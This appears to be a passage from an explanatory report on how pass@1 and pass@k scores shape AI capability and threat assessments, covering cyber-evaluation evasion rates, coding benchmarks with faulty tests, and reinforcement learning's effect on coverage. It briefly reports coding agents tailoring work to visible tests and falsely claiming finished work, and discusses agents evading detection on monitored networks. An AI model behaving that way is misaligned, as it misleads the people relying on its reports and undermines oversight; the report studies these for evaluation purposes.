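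Some of Irregular's shorter challenges test evasion, the ability to get past detection and other defences. The table gives average success rates from the GPT-5.4 card and Irregular's later assessment.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 73% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 48% | 51% | 52% |

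The challenges may not be identical across the three columns, but evasion, which matters most on a monitored network, hardly improved while the other two skills reached their maximum. A real security team could be much better or worse than the defences in the test, so a 52% success rate on these challenges doesn't mean a 52% chance of evading one. AISI plans to build simulated networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time, where, unlike in these challenges, an agent's failed attempts would count against it.

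## What do coding and research evaluations report?

A failed attempt usually has minor consequences in programming, unlike in a live attack. A developer who has tests can ask a model for a hundred versions of a function, run the tests on each and delete the ones that fail. Pass@k therefore seemed a natural score for code when Chen and colleagues introduced it under that name in 2021. But it reflects this developer's chance of getting a working function only if their tests are as good as the evaluator's.

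The model or its user can run visible tests during the work, while the evaluator runs hidden tests after the model has finished. Only a visible test can act as a selector, because a hidden test can show that one of the hundred versions was correct but can't help the developer find it. A developer who wants a new feature may have plenty of tests for what the software already does but none for the feature itself.

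### AlphaCode and the limit on submissions

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested AlphaCode on programming contest problems, which usually come with one or two example tests and are judged on many more hidden ones. The paper reported n@k, the share of problems solved when a model writes k programs but may submit only n of them, so the score also depends on how the system selects its submissions. The system can select them by any method that uses only information a contestant would have. If n equals k, the measure is pass@k.

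Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for one problem, 20 of them pass the example tests, and 4 of those 20 are correct. Pass@1 is 0.4% and pass@1000 is 100%. Submitting one of the 20 at random succeeds 20% of the time, so 1@1000 is 20%. Submitting ten of the 20 raises the chance of success to about 96%.

Li and colleagues list both measures for OpenAI's Codex on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty.

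| Measure | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 1@1000 | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |
| 5@1000 | 24.52% | 3.23% | 3.08% |
| pass@1000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |

Using the example tests to choose a single submission recovered about 89% of the gain from extra samples on introductory problems and 70% on interview problems. On HumanEval, choosing by the model's own confidence recovered only about a sixth of the gain.

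These figures probably make the example tests look more reliable than they are, because the hidden tests in APPS were weak. Li and colleagues took 50 problems that a small AlphaCode model had apparently solved, read one solution to each, and found that 60% of the solutions were wrong. On their own benchmark, CodeContests, which has stricter tests, AlphaCode still solved far fewer problems than it would have with a perfect selector. Their largest model wrote a million programs for each problem. On 92% of the problems, at least one program passed the example tests, but with ten submissions the system solved only 34%.

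Li and colleagues also entered AlphaCode's programs in past contests on the Codeforces website, where the judge tells contestants whether a submission passed. Contestants can therefore use the hidden tests to find a correct program, but each wrong submission carries a penalty. With at most ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode's average ranking was in the top 54.3%, and it used an average of 2.4 submissions per solved problem. Without the limit, its ranking improved only to the top 48.8%, while the average number of submissions per solved problem rose to 28.8. One easy problem took 359 wrong submissions before a correct one.

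### How coding benchmarks count attempts now

On SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks, a coding agent edits a real codebase, runs any tests it can find or write, and submits one patch (a set of changes), which hidden tests then check. In AlphaCode's terms, the agent's pass@1 is 1@k, where k is the number of versions it tried before it settled on one, and the score doesn't show k.

Evaluators differ in how many times they repeat an evaluation. Bjarnason and colleagues found that most papers run an agent once per task, while *ExecCritic* (2026), a study of agents that repair software, averages its SWE-bench Verified scores over three runs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* cites a rise in the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but doesn't state how many attempts either figure is based on.

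### When the hidden tests are wrong

That rise was one reason OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, and it published the results in July 2026. Five months earlier, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had examined the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct work.

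SWE-bench Pro had similar problems. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while a panel of experienced engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no others scores 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least ten points must have come from broken tasks. Models can pass some broken tasks, and extra attempts make a pass more likely whether the tests are too strict or too lenient.

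Overly strict tests check for details that are not in the instructions, such as a particular way of building the feature. Suppose a model writes a correct solution 90% of the time, but only one in ten of those solutions passes the test. The measured pass@1 is 9%, and pass@10 is 61%. Here the extra attempts correct an error in the score, since the model could already do the task.

Lenient tests pass incomplete solutions. The agent-assisted review found that this was the main fault in 4.1% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the engineers found 9.4%. These are shares of tasks, so they don't measure how often a wrong attempt passes. If a model can't do these tasks but each incomplete attempt has a 20% chance of passing, these false passes add 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points to its pass@1 and 3.7 to 8.4 points to its pass@10.

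The error can be much larger if every task has slightly lenient tests. If a wrong attempt passes with probability f, a model that never solves a task will have an apparent pass@k equal to the true pass@k of a model that solves it with probability f on each attempt.

| Chance that a wrong attempt passes (f) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
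| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |

If tests wrongly pass 1% of incorrect attempts, a model that can't do the task scores about 1% on pass@1 but about 63% on pass@100, which makes its pass@100 score nearly meaningless. These figures assume that incorrect attempts pass independently of one another. If the model makes the same mistake every time and the tests always catch it, both scores stay at zero.

In the same hand check of AlphaCode's solutions, Li and colleagues found that 30% of the solutions they read that had passed HumanEval's tests were wrong, as were 62% of those for an early version of CodeContests. The model had 200 attempts per problem on HumanEval and a million on CodeContests, and they note that fewer attempts tend to produce fewer false passes. After they added tests to CodeContests, bringing the average to about 204 per problem, and removed problems with too few, the rate fell to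 4% (two of 50 solutions).

### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent without good visible tests can write its own. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how well these tests catch mistakes. They gave agents written specifications for 165 open-source applications and asked for a complete set of tests for each. They then ran each set on faulty copies of the application, 74 on average, each of which broke one requirement.

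In a separate exercise, the agents built the applications from the same specifications. The last column gives the average share of the benchmark's reference tests that these applications passed.

| Model | Faulty copies caught | Tests that accept the correct program | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
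| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

Even the best agent's tests would accept a program with one of these faults 44.5% of the time. In one case, the specification required a command to accept several file paths, and the faulty copy ignored the second. Opus tested the command with two paths and caught the fault, while Sol tested it with one and missed it.

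Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they can't verify. This slightly overstates both how well agents build and how poorly they verify. The 91.8% pass rate is the share of reference tests passed, not the share of programs that work. The median application had 679 reference tests, so a program with that pass rate would fail about 56 of them. The planted faults were also unusually hard to catch, since most were detected by only one reference test each. A typical failed attempt probably has several faults. If it had five, and the agent's tests caught each one independently 55.5% of the time, all five would escape detection only about 2% of the time. Reasoning effort also matters, as Sol's rate rose from 31.3% at its low setting to 46.5% at its very high setting.

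Agents did better on smaller programs. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services and write its own tests, which caught 85.1% of 46 planted faults. A second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the first copy's conversation, wrote tests that caught 95.4%. The two sets of tests did equally well on 34 of the faults, so the difference came from the other 12. In one case, the first copy had correctly tied a payment identifier to the user rather than the login session, but never tested this. Tests written by GPT-5.5 did no better than the first copy's own.

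More thorough tests can also reject good work. The second copy's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. A defect in the software that ran the tests caused 6 of those errors, and the other 8 remained after Sion and April corrected for it. An agent that requires candidates to pass every test could therefore discard most of its correct ones. *ExecCritic* likewise found that weak tests from a separate agent could make repair agents perform worse, while strong ones helped.

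*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent that used tests to guide its search for a fix. The model wrote the tests from the bug report alone, and the system kept only those that failed on the original code, since a test that already passes can't show that the bug is gone. With these tests and several other changes, one model solved 28 of 52 tasks, up from 24, and another solved 34, up from 29. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tests, and each figure comes from a single run, so luck could account for some of the gain.

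An agent that works towards visible tests may pass them without doing what the user wanted. This didn't happen in Sion and April's study, where Sonnet 5.5's finished programs passed every visible and hidden test in all 15 runs, but the services were small and the specifications precise. Sion and April cite an earlier benchmark, SpecBench, in which the gap between visible and hidden results grew with the size of the program. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build other agents, found that the coding agents tailored their work to the visible cases and rarely met the requirement on new ones. They also claimed to have finished work when their own records showed otherwise. A developer who relies on an agent's report that its tests pass may therefore have a much lower success rate than the visible tests suggest.

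### When one flawed output is enough

Pass@k gives credit for the best output, so it is a poor score when the danger comes from bad outputs. Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *CIPHER* about cryptographic code, which encrypts data or checks identities. Code with a secret key written into it can pass every functional test, yet anyone who finds the key can read the data.

One study tested seven models on 150 Python tasks, each with three prompts. One prompt encouraged an insecure shortcut, one gave no advice on security, and one asked for good practice. With five outputs per prompt, the share that contained at least one flaw ranged from 56.0% for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B to 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all seven models, asking for secure code lowered the share only from 74.2% to 71.7%.

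Manolov and colleagues write that a flaw remains exploitable even if other samples are clean, but this is true only if somebody uses the flawed sample. Their argument therefore applies to a developer who can't tell flawed samples from clean ones, and to a company that puts many outputs into use. Suppose 56% of a model's outputs are flawed and every task is equally hard. The chance that at least one of five outputs is clean is about 94%. If a company uses five outputs in five parts of its software, the chance that all of them are clean is 1.6%. An attacker needs only one flaw, so the attacker's chance of finding something to exploit is more than 98%, which is the pass@5 when flawed outputs are counted as successes.

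The danger is smaller than these figures imply, because the benchmark counts some weaknesses that an attacker couldn't use directly, such as code that makes it hard to switch to a newer signature method. GPT-4o judged the outputs and agreed with human experts on about 86% of those the experts checked. The models tested are no longer the strongest available. Still, the share of flawed outputs is the right figure for an agent that adds code to a product without review. A person can do better only with a reliable security check.

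### Research tasks with and without a score to read

Some AI research tasks give the agent a score to improve. In RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks that METR released in 2024, the agent can read its own score as it works. If the task is to make a program run faster, the agent can write twenty versions, time them all and keep the fastest. It doesn't need a person to choose, so the best of k attempts is a fair measure of what it can do alone, if it has the time and computing power to make them.

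A score that the agent can read may still mislead it. If ten versions are equally good and the measurement error has a standard deviation of two points, the best-looking version will appear about three points better than it is. With a hundred versions, the overestimate is about five points. Either an agent or a person can remove this error with a fresh measurement of the chosen version.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A, an evaluation in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, contains 20 problems from the company's own research. Each delayed a major project by at least a day and took a team more than a day to solve. The model gets the code and the records of past runs and must explain what went wrong, for example why a training run behaved strangely. OpenAI reports the results as pass@1, and the best model in the card, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 8.33%.

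A score of 8.33% can't come from one attempt at each of 20 problems, but it can come from five successes in 60 attempts, so OpenAI may have run the model three times on each problem. In that case, the five successes came from two to five problems, so pass@3 was between 10% and 25%.

A person directing research could use some of those extra answers by collecting ten explanations, trying the fix each one suggests in a small experiment, and seeing whether the fault disappears. At a pass@1 of 8.33%, the chance that the ten include a correct explanation is at most 58%, and lower if the model can never solve some of the problems. Whether this is worth doing depends on how long each check takes. At half a day each, testing all ten takes five days, which may be longer than the team would need to find the fault on its own. If a check takes ten minutes, even a model that is usually wrong could save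 time.

An agent working alone could run the same small experiments if it had permission and could reproduce the fault. But some faults may appear only in a training run too large to repeat, and the agent would then have to act on one explanation without knowing whether it was right. With a success rate of 8.33%, it would be wrong 11 times in 12, and each mistake could waste an expensive run. Pass@1 is therefore a better guide than pass@k to that agent's usefulness.

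OpenAI used this test, along with others, to conclude that GPT-5.4 Thinking had not reached its "High" level of AI self-improvement, which it defines as matching a capable mid-career research engineer. In the same card, OpenAI's assessment of cyber attacks relies partly on tests that count one success in 16 attempts as a pass. Pass@1 is a less cautious basis for ruling out a capability, because a laboratory that can easily check answers could get better results from the model than its pass@1 score indicates. The choice of pass@1 probably didn't change the conclusion on this test, since even with a pass@3 of 25%, the best model would fail to explain 15 of the 20 problems.

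## Does reinforcement learning reduce what a model can solve in many attempts?

Training can move pass@1 and pass@k in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way of improving models at mathematics and programming, usually raises pass@1. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about what it does to pass@k. Some think it only makes a model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally, while eliminating some rarer successes. Others think it can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

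### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from a base model, which here means the model before reinforcement learning. The developer has the model attempt a problem with a known answer several times, for example eight. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. It repeats this with other problems, often for hundreds of steps.

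GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores each attempt against the rest of its group. If attempt i has reward r_i, its score, called the advantage, is:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. On a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success.

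RLVR therefore works mainly by strengthening whatever already succeeds sometimes. But the same parameters produce the answers to every problem, so a change that helps with one can hurt another. In a made-up example, training raises a model's success rate per attempt from 20% to 80% on an easier task but lowers it from 2% to 0.1% on a harder one.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
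|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 8 | 49.1% | 50.4% |
| 9 | 51.6% | 50.4% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The untrained model has the higher pass@k from k = 9 onward. The trained model can still solve the harder task, but it needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 149 before training. So a model whose pass@256 falls may still have the ability but need more attempts to use it, in this case about 20 times as many.

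### Where the curves cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in real models. DeepSeek researchers had noticed it while developing GRPO, but they had tested only one model on two mathematics benchmarks. Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The models came from several families, and all were openly available and had at most 32 billion parameters. The tests covered six mathematics benchmarks, three coding benchmarks and two sets of problems with diagrams. On the mathematics benchmarks, each model made 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples.

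With one attempt, the trained models were ahead. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models passed them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the strongest trained models began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models still overtook them. The coding and diagram results followed the same pattern.

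The base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved, plus several more. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On about 50 consecutive coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in per cent.

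| Training steps | Training problems | Test problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9, 67.2 | 10.2, 69.1 | 34.5, 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1, 66.3 | 25.1, 68.3 | 74.4, 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6, 65.3 | 27.1, 66.6 | 75.4, 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5, 64.3 | 28.3, 63.9 | 76.3, 95.4 |

In this run, most of the gain in pass@1 on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by less than a percentage point, or about seven of the 821 problems. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

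Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently overtake trained ones, which is slightly stronger than their figures support. On MATH500, the models trained with each of their six algorithms scored at or above the base model at k = 256. On the 821 test problems, three of the six were level with it or slightly ahead. The differences are too small to show that those algorithms widened coverage, and they don't show that it narrowed.

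The narrowing may occur because training makes a model's attempts more alike. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lost variety seems to explain only part of the difference.

Yue and colleagues also asked whether the trained model reasons in ways that the base model doesn't. For two AIME problems, they measured how well the base model predicted each word of the trained model's solutions. The solutions looked like ones the base model was already likely to write. Two problems is a very small sample, but the two models also overlapped in which problems they solved. From these results, they concluded that current RLVR doesn't create new reasoning and that the base model's reasoning ability limits the trained model's. They contrast RLVR with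 distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k they tested.

They suggest that the cause is how training finds its examples. There are too many possible texts for a model to find a good solution by chance, so it relies on what it learned earlier to produce sensible attempts, and the rewards reinforce attempts of that kind. An attempt that departs from them is likely to be nonsense and earn no reward.

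### Do lucky guesses inflate the base model's score?

Many mathematics benchmarks check only a short final answer, so an attempt can pass with bad reasoning. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right 0.1% of the time, and with 1,024 attempts would have a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once. A model that can narrow down the answer would do much better. As with lenient software tests, a small chance of a false pass on each attempt becomes a large one at high k.

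Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this is why base models catch up. They propose a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. A small reasoning model did most of the judging, and they checked its reliability by hand. Under this score, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every k up to 1,024.

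They also offer a proof that RLVR favours correct reasoning even though the verifier doesn't check the reasoning. The proof assumes that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose that 20% of attempts at a problem reason correctly, that 90% of those get the right answer, and that 10% of the others get it by luck. The mean reward is then 0.26. Under GRPO, the expected advantage is about +1.46 for an attempt with correct reasoning and −0.36 for one with faulty reasoning, so training makes correct reasoning more common.

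The assumption is reasonable, but the proof doesn't settle the dispute. It covers one problem at a time and applies only when a group of attempts includes both successes and failures. It therefore doesn't show that training helps with problems the base model never solves, or that getting better at one problem doesn't make the model worse at others.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing, so they read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest problems it could solve, those with a success rate below 5%.

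| Problems checked | Base model: problems with at least one valid solution | Trained model: problems with at least one valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with diagrams | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For the AIME check, they removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, leaving 18 of 30. They also excluded one problem where the base model had skipped steps and its reasoning was hard to judge. The models evidently guessed sometimes, but the base model did so no more often than the trained one. The researchers add that guessing is unlikely to explain their coding results, since a program has to pass every unit test.

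These checks cover a few dozen problems, and the ones on mathematics problems without diagrams used small models. Wen and colleagues checked a larger model on far more attempts, but they relied on an automatic judge. If the judge accepted a little faulty reasoning, that would mostly help the model that guesses more, presumably the base model, and so make their result more convincing. Their result would be less convincing if the judge marked down valid but untidy reasoning, because base models often write untidily. Coding is probably a better test, but the evidence there conflicts. Wen and colleagues cite another team's trained model that kept its lead on a recent version of LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks on which Yue and colleagues saw the base model overtake the trained one.

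How much lucky guesses matter also depends on how the model is used. A correct answer to a competition problem is useless to someone who can't tell it from the wrong ones, and they would need valid reasoning to do so. But an attacker who can test every result can use an exploit the model found by luck. Ordinary pass@k is therefore the relevant score for that attacker, and CoT-Pass@K would understate the danger because it excludes successes reached through invalid reasoning.

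### Would longer and broader training help?

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments stopped too soon and trained on too narrow a range of tasks, often mathematics alone. They claimed that a model needs many more steps before it starts to explore, and that prolonged training can then help it surpass its base model. They reported new patterns of reasoning after this training. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, cite *ProRL* as also finding that coverage grew most where the starting model was weak. However, Wen and colleagues note that *ProRL* also acknowledged some loss of pass@k.

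In the run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 kept falling as training went on, but the run can't show what longer training on a wide range of tasks would do. It used 128 problems per step from a set of 2,000, so each problem came up about 29 times in 450 steps. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on the test problems, so the model was increasingly learning the particular problems it was trained on. *ProRL* criticised this kind of narrow training.

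Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model could eventually surpass its base model with more training. When they increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@128 improved, but the base model still overtook it. They also suggest continued scaling, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as possible ways past the limit. Their claim concerns the methods of early 2025, and *ProRL* argues for changing those methods, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

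### A model in which every gain has a price

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, tries to settle the question with mathematics. In this model, an AI system has a fixed set of strategies that it uses on all tasks. On each attempt it picks one strategy at random, with probability w_j for strategy j. If strategy j solves task x with probability q_xj, the chance of solving the task in one attempt is:

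$$p_x=\sum_j w_j\,q_{xj}$$

Training changes only the probabilities w_j. Strategies that succeed more often on average across all tasks become more probable, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, others become less probable.

The two-task example fits this model. Suppose the untrained system uses strategy A in 24% of attempts and strategy B in 76%. A solves only the easier task, in 83% of the attempts that use it, and B solves only the harder task, in 2.6%. The system's success rates are therefore 20% on the easier task and 2% on the harder one. Training increases A's share because A has a much higher average success rate across the two tasks. When that share reaches 96%, the system solves the easier task in 80% of attempts and the harder one in 0.1%.

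Liu proves that if each strategy can solve some tasks that no other strategy can, any rise in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one task. Whether the pass@k curves cross depends on whether only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest tasks. If so, training takes weight away from all of those strategies, and the base model must lead at large enough k. In simulations, the curves crossed in all 400 cases where this second condition held and in none of the 400 where it failed.

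In the model, a developer could also forbid any task's success rate from falling below a chosen fraction of its original value. Lowering that fraction allows a larger gain in pass@1 but makes the curves cross at a smaller k. Setting it to 100% prevents the crossing, but it also prevents any gain in pass@1 when each strategy has tasks that only it can solve.

None of this holds if one strategy is good at nearly everything. Liu gives an example with three tasks and three strategies. One specialist always solves the first task and solves the second 90% of the time. Another always solves the second and solves the first 90% of the time. Both solve the third half the time. A generalist solves each of the first two tasks 96% of the time and always solves the third. Moving weight from the two specialists to the generalist in the right proportions improves performance on the second and third tasks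 without reducing it on the first.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" by assuming that training can make a system use a strategy more often but can't improve a strategy or produce a new one. The dispute is about whether real training has this limit, so the theorem shows how a crossing can arise but doesn't prove that one must occur.

There is also little evidence from real models. Liu uses published results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, in which the trained model led the base model by 14.9 points at k = 1 and 3.0 at k = 64, but trailed it by 0.8 at k = 256. The figures for k = 1 and k = 256 match those in the table from Yue and colleagues, so they may come from the same experiment. When the model was trained with a method meant to keep answers varied, it stayed ahead up to k = 256. Liu describes the comparison as corroboration, not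 proof.

### A trained model that stays ahead

The AuXSpec experiment is a clear case of a trained model that keeps its lead as the number of attempts grows. Wang and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to translate plain-language programming problems into formal specifications, which state precisely what counts as a correct solution. The model writes them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 19,500 examples, then applied reinforcement learning, and tested the model from before and after reinforcement learning on 300 new problems.

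| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 18.7% | 65.7% |
| pass@256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |
| Problems that only this version solved | 1 | 33 |

The trained model solved more problems with 8 attempts (88.2%) than the earlier version did with 256. The earlier version was still improving, but by less with each doubling of k, gaining 5.8 points, then 4.3, then 2.7. If the gains kept shrinking at about that rate, its score would level off between 90% and 93%. An extrapolation from three numbers is fragile, and the earlier version could still overtake the trained model beyond 256 attempts.

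Several features of the training may explain the difference from Yue and colleagues' results. The model went through its 13,637 training tasks once. It also received partial credit, such as 0.1 for a specification that didn't compile and 0.2 for one that compiled but failed its tests. In 37% of the groups for specification tasks, no attempt fully succeeded. The model would have learned nothing from those groups with an all-or-nothing reward, but with partial credit, attempts received different scores in 88% of those groups. In addition, 40% of each training batch consisted of failed attempts for the model to repair using error messages, which is close to the interaction that Yue and colleagues had recommended.

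The task itself may matter as much. The share of the model's attempts that failed to compile fell from 49% early in training to 15.5% by the end, across all its tasks, which included writing and repairing programs as well as specifications. Writing Lean that compiles helps with every problem, so the model may have acquired something like Liu's generalist strategy. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues didn't test Liu's conditions.

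The comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning alone would add to a model that had only been pretrained. AI judges also helped decide which specifications passed, both in training and in the test, so the model may have partly learned what the judges accept. Experts reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90. On Verina, a benchmark that compares specifications with expert-written ones, pass@4 rose from 77.2% to 90.5%, which suggests the improvement is real. However, four attempts are too few to test whether the pass@k curves cross.

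Training methods other than reinforcement learning can also narrow a model. In a side experiment from the same project, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate the larger one's word choices while writing its own answers. On the easier Verina problems, the smaller model's pass@1 rose from 39.8% to 44.7%, while its pass@4 fell from 75.9% to 63.0%. Yue and colleagues had found that distillation widened coverage, but their student learned from a much stronger model's solutions. Here the teacher had trained on the same data as the student, so the student had little new to learn from it.

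### Rewarding pass@k directly

If ordinary training neglects rare successes, a developer can reward the model for pass@k instead. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, explain how this changes the training. Differentiating the formula for pass@k on a task with success rate p gives:

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to adjust the model. For each task, training for pass@k therefore adjusts the model in the same direction as training for pass@1, but with a different weight. The weight is k times the probability that k − 1 other attempts all fail, so a success counts for more when it is likely to be the only one.

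In the two-task example with k = 10, the harder task starts with a weight of 8.3 and the easier one with 1.3. If the easier task reached 80%, its weight would fall to about 0.000005, and nearly all the training effort would go into the harder task. The weighting can't help with a task that the model never solves, because there is no success to reinforce. A developer who needs reliability also has little reason to use it, since a task's weight falls close to zero long before the model solves the task every time.

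Other methods adjust GRPO's advantages instead of deriving the update from pass@k. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the two approaches are closely related, and that at least one of these methods in effect maximises a transformed version of pass@k.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) improves on an earlier method of this type. Its method credits each attempt with the amount by which it is expected to beat the best of k − 1 others, then makes the updates less noisy by subtracting a baseline so that the advantages in each group average zero. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 was 5.2% higher than with the earlier method for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4% higher for a 3-billion-parameter one. So the reward developers choose affects how much coverage a model keeps, and a fall in pass@k is partly a result of that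 choice.

### What this means for threat models

None of these studies tested hacking or any other harmful task, so their consequences for threat models are a matter of inference.

An agent can become much more likely to succeed in a single attempt while its pass@k stays flat or falls. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the test problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. If the problems had been attacks, an evaluator who looked only at pass@256 would have reported a slight decline in danger, even though an agent with one chance had become nearly three times as likely to succeed. The same can happen at the values of k that developers use. In the two-task example, pass@1 rises from 11% to 40% while pass@12 falls from 57% to 51%.

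A trained model's pass@1 score can understate what a person could get from the base model, if they can easily retry many times and recognise a success. In the same run, the trained model's pass@1 was 28.3% and the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%. About 36 of the 41 points between them come from the extra attempts, which the person could also make with the trained model, and only about 5 come from switching to the base model. Ignoring retries would therefore be a larger mistake than testing the wrong version of the model.

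The person also needs access to the base model. The base models in these studies are free to download, but a company may sell access only to its finished model. Base models can be awkward to use, too. Yue and colleagues found that theirs often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses, which is a bigger problem for an agent that has to issue hundreds of valid commands than for a model that only has to give a short answer.

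Long tasks may also behave differently from the mathematics problems. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and training raises the success rate of each step from 80% to 95%. The chance of completing the attack in one attempt rises from about 0.001% to 7.7%. With 256 attempts, the untrained model has a 0.4% chance of at least one success, and the trained model is almost certain to succeed. The trained model can do more in practice because it is more consistent on each step, even though it learned no new kind of step. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, but the example suggests that even if the untrained model overtakes the trained one within a few dozen attempts on short problems, it may not do so on long ones.

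The closest evidence from hacking is the self-training in Wei and colleagues' experiment, which showed the same trade-off after ten passes. But that model had only 32 billion parameters, and it was imitating its own successes, which isn't reinforcement learning. Among frontier models, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both pass@1 and pass@4 in OpenAI's reverse-engineering test. However, the two models may differ in much besides reinforcement learning, and Sol could still overtake Astra with many more than four attempts. To find out whether reinforcement learning has this effect, a developer would have to test the same frontier model before and after it, with hundreds of attempts at each task.

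## What must an evaluation report for the reader to judge a given threat?

A reader can't calculate a model's pass@1 from its pass@12, or the reverse. A model with a pass@12 of 50% might solve half the tasks on every attempt and never solve the rest, which gives a pass@1 of 50%. Or it might have a 5.6% chance of solving each task on any attempt, which gives a pass@1 of 5.6%.

Publishing both scores would be enough for this case but not for others. A reader may need pass@50, or the chance of success for an attacker who risks detection at every failure. Evaluators can't anticipate every threat, but they can publish the facts readers need to calculate the relevant score themselves.

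| What to report | What a reader can work out from it |
|---|---|
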